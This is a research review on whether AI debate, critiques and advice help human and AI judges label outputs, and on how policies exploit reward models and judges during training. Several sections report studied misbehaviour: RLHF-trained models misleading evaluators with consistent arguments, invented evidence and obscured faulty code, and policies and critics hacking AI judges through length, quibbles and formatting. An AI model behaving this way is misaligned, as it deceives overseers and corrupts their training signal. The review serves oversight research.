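If most labellers overlook the same flaw, collecting more labels won't correct the error, but an AI that points out the flaw could. Since 2022, researchers have tested this with debates, critiques and plain advice, and the results conflict. None of these experiments used an AI trained to persuade the judge, so the results show what help can do before a model has learned which arguments are persuasive.

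### Why the early debate experiments disagreed

The first experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of difficult questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers argue for the right answer to each question and for a wrong one. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Short quotations from the story made the crowdworkers more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

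The writers had not responded to each other, so Parrish and colleagues added rebuttals in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges, who now had up to five minutes, chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted. Most of the debaters were students with experience of competitive debating. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Before the arguments began, judges had nearly always put the odds close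 to 50%, so both formats helped them a lot.

Debate probably did better because a dishonest expert working alone can leave out the passage that would expose the lie, while in a debate the opponent can quote it. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy to experts who obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate did no better than consultancy, perhaps because the model was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

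Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find that AI debaters made both human and AI judges more accurate. Here too, the judges could not see the story being debated. In a few tests without a hidden text, debate was no better than letting the judge answer directly, although the judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters.

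When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can supply facts the judge can't get any other way. Parrish's judges could look up some of those facts themselves, so they had less to learn from the arguments. Most labellers can see the whole answer but lack the time or knowledge to assess it, so experiments with a hidden text may overstate how much debate would improve their labels.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

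Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, most of which had no hidden text. AI models served as both judges and debaters. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task.

Consultancy is an easy format to beat because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. If a judge sides with the consultant 70% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right, the judge will be right in only 50% of cases. If the same consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 88% of the time, the judge would be right in 65% of cases (0.88 × 70% + 0.12 × 30%), despite being no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

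The judge's accuracy with no help at all is a harder standard. This is how debates between two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro compared with it on text questions where nothing was hidden:

| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

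When the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate. But all the judges were more accurate when they read the article themselves than when they relied on the debate.

Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the AI chose which answer to defend, as it would in practice. In consultancy, judges mostly accepted its choice whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued against that choice, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also some right ones. Extra rounds of argument made no significant difference, and stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy only slightly. The researchers suspect that judging debates was unfamiliar to the judge models, which had been trained mostly on direct questions.

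### What a critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a fairer form of consultancy. In both, one model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. In debate, a second model, the critic, also decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for its view. A weaker model then reads everything and judges whether the solution is right.

The researchers did not use plain accuracy, because it flatters a judge that approves everything. For right solutions and wrong solutions separately, they calculated

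F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

and averaged the two figures to get a score called macro-F1. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1. It also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, according to a review of the transcripts.

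| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

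The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less once it had the critic's opinion, and often just summarised it. In the other three pairings, the critic was the better classifier and the judge kept checking. These two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, which may partly explain their gains. Simpler instructions for the judge cut the gain for the larger Qwen models to 7.3 points.

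Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the three successful pairings. On the programming problems, a second consultant helped judges less than a critic did, so the gain there did not come just from giving the judge more to read. The critic mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions, which they approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

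In the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts as labels without a judge. A judge is worth including only if it catches the critic's mistakes, but these judges improved mostly by adopting the critic's correct verdicts.

### Human judges who begin with a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people, using questions about recent developments in science and technology that few of them would know well. One was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced each group so that about half the people began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

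The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people who read a debate and judged alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

On a choice between two statements, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It represents 53 of 92 people, and if everyone had guessed at random, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The low starting point also makes the rise look larger, because a debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%.

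The way people changed their minds after the debate shows that they were not just guessing. 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one. Only 4 of the 38 people who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one, while about 19 would have if everyone had guessed. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

The results for people with a false general belief matter most for reward models, because those people resemble labellers who share a mistake. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but most of them were still wrong, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn the wrong answer. A mixed group of labellers would do better. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving confident people more weight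 raised the figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges had less to gain from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debate added little. Several of these models were far more accurate without a debate than people were with one, so on these questions a developer would have got better labels by asking one of them directly.

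An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had more encouraging results for people with strong opinions. Participants judged claims about COVID-19, and debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, both among people who accepted the scientific consensus and among sceptics. When people who accepted the consensus stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20 points with consultancy and 10 with debate. Such overconfidence matters if a developer gives confident labels extra weight.

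### How much the style of an argument matters

People judging a debate may be swayed by the style of an argument as well as its evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a more manipulative style, using the same facts from the story. That side accused the real culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2.

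A shift of that size matters when accuracy is close to 50%. If it applied to the debates in Carro's study, and only the side arguing for the false statement used the style, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 49%. But Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so ordinary persuasive writing may have a weaker effect. They also instructed the models to write this way, and did not test whether models would learn to do so themselves.

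Noticing manipulation may help people resist it. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. But only 30% identified it, and they may have been better judges to begin with.

People were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this gap, because the study used only four stories and kept the order the same within each one. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

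### Advice without a debate

Most AI help is simpler than a debate. A person sees the AI's advice and then decides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of such advice, distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

Both affect the accuracy of the final decision. If the AI is right with probability a, people end up right on a share k of the cases where it is right and a share w of those where it is wrong, so

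accuracy with advice = a × k + (1 − a) × w

People therefore improve on the AI only if the errors they correct outnumber the good advice they spoil. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of correct advice:

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy lost by rejecting good advice | Share of AI errors people must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5 points | 12% |
| 90% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| 95% | 4.75 points | 95% |
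| 99% | 4.95 points | Impossible |

Past experiments fit this arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better one when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, participants using a chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 points, probably because it still made many mistakes they could catch.

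A stronger AI makes fewer mistakes for people to catch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on 952 questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of them, and the majority answer of a small group of people was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the people or the model had it would have given 77.8% accuracy. Choosing between their answers by stated confidence gave only 69.3%, because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

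The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions where the model's preferred answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions where that answer was wrong. About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the model already had right.

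Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. They saw people settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, and use suggestions as a shortcut on tedious tasks. But people did not become less accurate where the model was wrong, so many may have known too little to do better. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of the mistakes.

Breaking questions into smaller ones had uneven effects. It raised people's accuracy by 25 points on the hardest questions about long texts, lowered it by 42 points on difficult science questions, and made no difference on detecting deception. These figures rest on small numbers of questions. In the deception tests, the model's smaller questions covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI in that conversation was behaving suspiciously, so answering them well couldn't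 make up for the missing question.

Reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did much better. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The reviewers assessed cases one legal requirement at a time. They were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement when they worked alone, but with its help they were more accurate than the assistant alone on most of them. They accepted some of its bad recommendations but caught the majority. Errors may be easier to find when each requirement is assessed separately than when a whole piece of work gets a single verdict, although the reviewers' knowledge could also explain the difference.

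### Labellers who stop checking

Labellers who can catch an AI's mistakes may still decide that looking for them isn't worth the effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analysed this for people who review an AI's suggested labels. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a labeller who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability q(e). The final label is right with probability

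1 − p × (1 − q(e))

A labeller who accepts every suggestion is right with probability 1 − p, so effort adds only p × q(e). In a simple case, q(e) equals e, the effort costs the labeller e²/2, and each correct label earns a payment R. The labeller then gains most by choosing e = R × p. To keep effort at 0.5, the developer has to pay 5 per correct label if the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 if it errs 1% of the time, and 500 if it errs 0.1% of the time. (On this scale, full effort costs the labeller 0.5.)

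Yin and colleagues proved that the necessary payment grows without limit under any rule that rewards only accuracy. Random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other labellers don't avoid the problem, because a labeller who copies a nearly perfect AI will nearly always pass the checks and earn the bonuses.

Their solution is to plant errors, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs to train a critic. In a small share of tasks with known answers, the developer replaces the AI's suggestion with a wrong one and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. In the simple case, effort then equals the share of tasks with planted errors times the bonus, however accurate the AI is. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort stays at 0.5 and the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task.

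This only works if labellers can't recognise the planted errors. The analysis also assumes that they weigh pay against effort, whereas real labellers may check because they take pride in their work or skip checks because they are bored. It does explain why help can become less useful as it improves. When a critic is right 99% of the time, labellers have little reason to look for the 1% it gets wrong. If those errors follow a pattern, different labellers can make the same mistakes in their labels.

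### Comparing kinds of help on the same labels

No experiment has yet compared these kinds of help on the work that labellers actually do. A decisive one would take comparisons with gold labels, let labellers see both answers in full, and randomly assign them to one of these conditions, with equal time in each:

| What labellers see | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| Only the two answers | How accurate people are alone |
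| The AI's verdict without reasons | How much they gain by copying |
| One AI critique | Whether reasons help them check |
| A full debate | Whether an opponent adds anything to a single critique |

The researchers should also score the AI's own verdicts. If people who read the AI's critique are no more accurate than the AI, the developer might as well use the AI's labels. If the people are more accurate, the results should show whether they corrected the AI's errors or were only luckier on close cases.

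Several people need to judge each comparison to show where AI help turns a wrong majority into a right one. Raising judges' accuracy from 40% to 55% on misleading comparisons would improve a reward model more than raising it from 55% to 75% on ordinary ones, where the majority is already right.

The study would have to be much larger than those so far. Carro's study had 92 people who read a debate alone and 80 who questioned a consultant. Comparing groups of that size gives a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 21 percentage points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, a study would need about 1,250 independent judgments in each condition, and more if the same people judge many items.

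Measuring judges' accuracy when the AI is wrong requires the largest sample. If the AI's advice is right 90% of the time, 1,250 judgments include only 125 with bad advice. Researchers could plant extra errors, but people who often see bad advice will probably check more carefully than ordinary labellers. If errors stay as rare as they are in practice, each condition with AI help would need 12,500 judgments to include 1,250 with bad advice.

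## Do better labels survive training against them?

The experiments with critiques and debates measured how well people judged a fixed set of outputs. But during training, the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, so the reward model can become less accurate even though nobody has changed it.

In the earlier example, the reward model was 80% accurate because it got all the misleading cases wrong, and these made up 20% of the total. If training raises their share to 60%, the same reward model is 40% accurate.

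Better labels delay this. Suppose a reward model trained on expert labels were wrong in only 4% of cases. The table shows what happens as training multiplies the odds of such a case.

| Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if 20% were misleading at first | Accuracy if 4% were misleading at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 80% | 96% |
| 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 36 | 10% | 40% |

Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy gives this multiplier as e^(lead/β), where β is the penalty strength, so halving β squares the multiplier, for example from 6 to 36. The better reward model therefore also falls to 40% accuracy, but only when β is halved.

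### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the labeller and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against these, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

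They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over its outputs. This logarithm is the same one that appears in the penalty. They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed two simple curves, with constants a and b that depend on the reward model:

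best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at a gold score of 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. Picking from 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, gives a gold score of only 0.66, although the smaller reward model's score for the chosen answers keeps rising.

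The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the large model always chose the answer it scored higher. So even perfect labels don't prevent overoptimisation. The smaller reward models had to generalise from a limited number of comparisons, and optimisation led the policies to answers on which the reward models generalised badly. More comparisons and larger reward models both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

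Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of error. If a reward is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve, then

rise in quality per point of reward = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise variance is one quarter of the quality variance, each extra point of reward brings 0.8 points of quality. This noise lowers *a* and slows the improvement, but it can't make quality fall. The researchers attribute the fall, and so most of *b*, to outputs unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

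In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't improve the score at any given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. Removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons.

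Gao and colleagues name labellers' own mistakes as a second source of overoptimisation, but their experiment could not capture these because the large model's scores were correct by definition.

### Accuracy as a guide to the policy

If a policy can seek out a reward model's errors, their location may matter as much as their number. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. They produced ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels at random. Each model in turn then defined the truth for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated

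share of possible gain = gain from training against the other model / gain from training against the true one

with both gains measured by the true model's scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. More accurate reward models usually led to better policies, but policies trained against equally accurate ones could differ widely.

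The best predictor for reinforcement learning was accuracy on pairs with one excellent answer and one middling answer, while for best-of-n it was accuracy on pairs with a middling answer and a poor one. This makes sense because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, towards answers near the top of the scale. A benchmark full of easy comparisons between good and bad answers doesn't test the judgments that matter late in training.

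*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that a reward model has to be accurate on the policy's own outputs. Reward models that did well on other systems' answers but badly on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen, Lou and colleagues found a weaker effect. Testing reward models on answers from the model being trained did not consistently improve the prediction. However, their reward models varied only in how many labels were flipped at random, so none was especially bad on one source of answers.

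A reward model also needs to give clearly different scores to the answers a policy already writes. Two reward models may rank ten answers identically, but if one scores them between 0.50 and 0.51 and the other between 0 and 1, the second gives the policy a much stronger signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, this spread correlated strongly with how much the reward rose in training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. Spread may help explain why, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. Those experiments used small, older reward models on one question-answering dataset, so they are a weak reason to want less accurate labels.

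### When training makes people worse judges

These experiments used a model as the standard of truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

The first task used QuALITY, the long-text questions from the debate experiments. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The second task was programming, where they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward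 agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the text, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written each output.

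| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more correct, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance. The last row includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. People didn't try less hard either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

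The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests, which the models had never seen. A policy can therefore learn to exploit weaknesses in people's judgment without interacting with those people, because the reward has the same weaknesses.

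A comparison run suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led people to approve more wrong outputs. The researchers repeated the training but rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test. The models gave correct outputs more often, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose far less than in the original training. On the reading questions, people more often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded persuasive explanations. On the programming task, people became more confident and better calibrated.

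A developer would have trouble noticing the problem, because people doing spot checks are prone to the same errors. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

The policies had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and the evaluators had little time and no AI help. Specialists with an hour and a good AI critic might have been harder to mislead. The experiment still shows that labels that are moderately reliable before training can be much less reliable on the outputs that training produces.

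### Debate as part of training

Few experiments have trained AIs to win debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did so on reading-comprehension questions and reported that judges became more accurate. But the debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training a model to debate improves the answers it would choose itself.

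Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdict replaces the human label. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers, and the researchers used those answers only to measure the results. The policy at first solved slightly fewer of the problems than the judge, which solved 67%, but it soon solved more.

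Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The policy, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, in the role of Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

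For comparison, the researchers trained one policy with the judge but no Bob, and another with an answer key in place of the judge.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

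They consider it more important that the gain lasted. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the 2-point difference suggests.

The judge also stayed reliable for longer with Bob. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Without Bob, the coefficient fell steadily as Alice learned to influence the judge through its text instead of solving the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

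### Keeping the critic from exploiting the judge

Bob could exploit the judge too. In early runs Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward for any excess. All three limits worked about equally well. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained without some such restriction will probably exploit the judge.

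A word limit can prevent valid criticism, since Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. It also didn't stop Bob from using other tactics. Bob often found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems and relied on emphatic formatting. Instructions to be honest made no difference by the end of training, because Bob's reward depended only on winning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this to some extent, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. In their view, Bob can argue like a determined lawyer as long as Alice learns to give correct solutions.

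When the debate had a weaker judge that couldn't reason before answering, one critique was no longer enough to keep verdicts stable. Letting Alice reply to Bob raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking about one solution. This is worrying because most reward models learn from such comparisons.

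Another test used the answer key to train Bob while Alice stayed fixed. Bob learned quite well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth, and a critic's knowledge improves the reward only if the judge acts on it. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn much from its verdicts, or it may have changed them too rarely.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by another team. Debate again made the policy's solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless criticism and the judge became less reliable. The other team had limited how much the policy could reason because it already solved most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable policy, which may explain why their judge remained more reliable.

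A policy can improve even while its judge gets less accurate. Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct, and that the judge at first approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so it is right 84% of the time. After the critic has learned to exploit it, the judge approves only 40% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and is right 57% of the time. Training still favours correct solutions, because a correct solution receives 0.35 more reward on average than a wrong one, down from 0.60. The policy may get worse once persuasive wrong solutions receive more reward than correct ones.

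Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. They cite other recent work that picked the best of many samples, in which a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Picking from samples optimises less strongly than reinforcement learning does, so a fixed critic may be good enough only for mild optimisation.

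### How fast policies find a judge's errors

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) compared 12 pairings of policies and judges on school mathematics problems. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge received a solution but not the correct answer, and output yes or no without reasoning first.

No pairing raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points, although the judges approved more and more answers. The table shows four judges of the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the problems before training. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

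| Judge | Skill at the start | Answers approved, start → step 150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% |

The more skilled a judge was initially, the less thoroughly the policy tended to fool it eventually (a rank correlation of −0.69 across all 12 pairings). The most skilled judge in the table prevented a decline but produced no improvement. When Wang used correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so the smaller policy's lack of progress may be partly due to the short training.

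Some researchers expect a policy to exploit a judge sooner when the judge has less of an advantage over it. Wang measured exploitation by how far the judge's approval rate for wrong answers had risen from its starting value toward 100%. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, the figure is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 50%. The smaller policy reached 50% against the 3B judge after about 26 steps. The larger policy took about 90 steps against the 7B judge, even though that judge had less of an advantage over its policy. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters more than its advantage over the policy, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

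A judge's size is an unreliable sign of its quality. Against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three different developers, the smaller policy eventually used up 37%, 67% and 85% of the room for error. All these judges were far weaker than the ones companies use now, and a judge that reasons before answering may be harder to exploit.

### Fresh labels during training

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then every round adds (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the total is

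gold score = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, the gold score is 4.2 after one round of length 10 and 7.7 after four rounds of length 2.5. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Fresh labels help only through the term with b, so they don't reduce the loss from random noise that lowers a.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds with small models. A larger reward model again provided the labels. Overoptimisation tended to shrink with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the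 safest choice, because policies that carried on from the previous round often couldn't recover from bad behaviour learned early.

The simulated labeller in this test was equally reliable in every round, but human labellers may not be. After the model was trained with the general reward, the people in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues approved 70% of the wrong answers they saw. If they labelled the data for the next round, the new reward model would probably learn to reward the same persuasive mistakes.

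New labels therefore correct the reward model's own errors but not the errors that labellers share, unless the labels come from experts or from people with enough help to spot those errors.

Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working as policies improve, because the critic improves along with the policy. They think debate is more likely to keep working than repeated updates to the reward model, but they didn't compare the two. A developer could also combine them by collecting new labels from people who have read a debate about the policy's latest outputs.

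### A test outside mathematics

Mathematics may be unusually favourable to debate, because a critic can point to a definite error and a judge can check it. With a research plan, the judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. But the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues may also understate what debate can do, because they asked the judge only about the final answer. A critic who found a flaw in the reasoning still had to persuade the judge that the answer was wrong.

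Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a proxy for the truth on such tasks. This would be cheap, but the stronger judge may share errors with the weaker one. Wang found that some wrong answers that fooled one family of judges also fooled a judge from another family. So experts with plenty of time would have to check at least a sample of the stronger judge's verdicts.

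A convincing experiment would train four copies of one policy on the same professional task, such as reviewing contracts that contain planted errors. The first copy would train against a fixed reward model, the second against a reward model that receives fresh labels, the third against a judge who reads debates, and the fourth with both fresh labels and debates. All four should have the same budget, including labellers' time. Experts who don't know which copy wrote an output would then grade samples from several points in training, because comparing the copies only at their best would hide any later decline.

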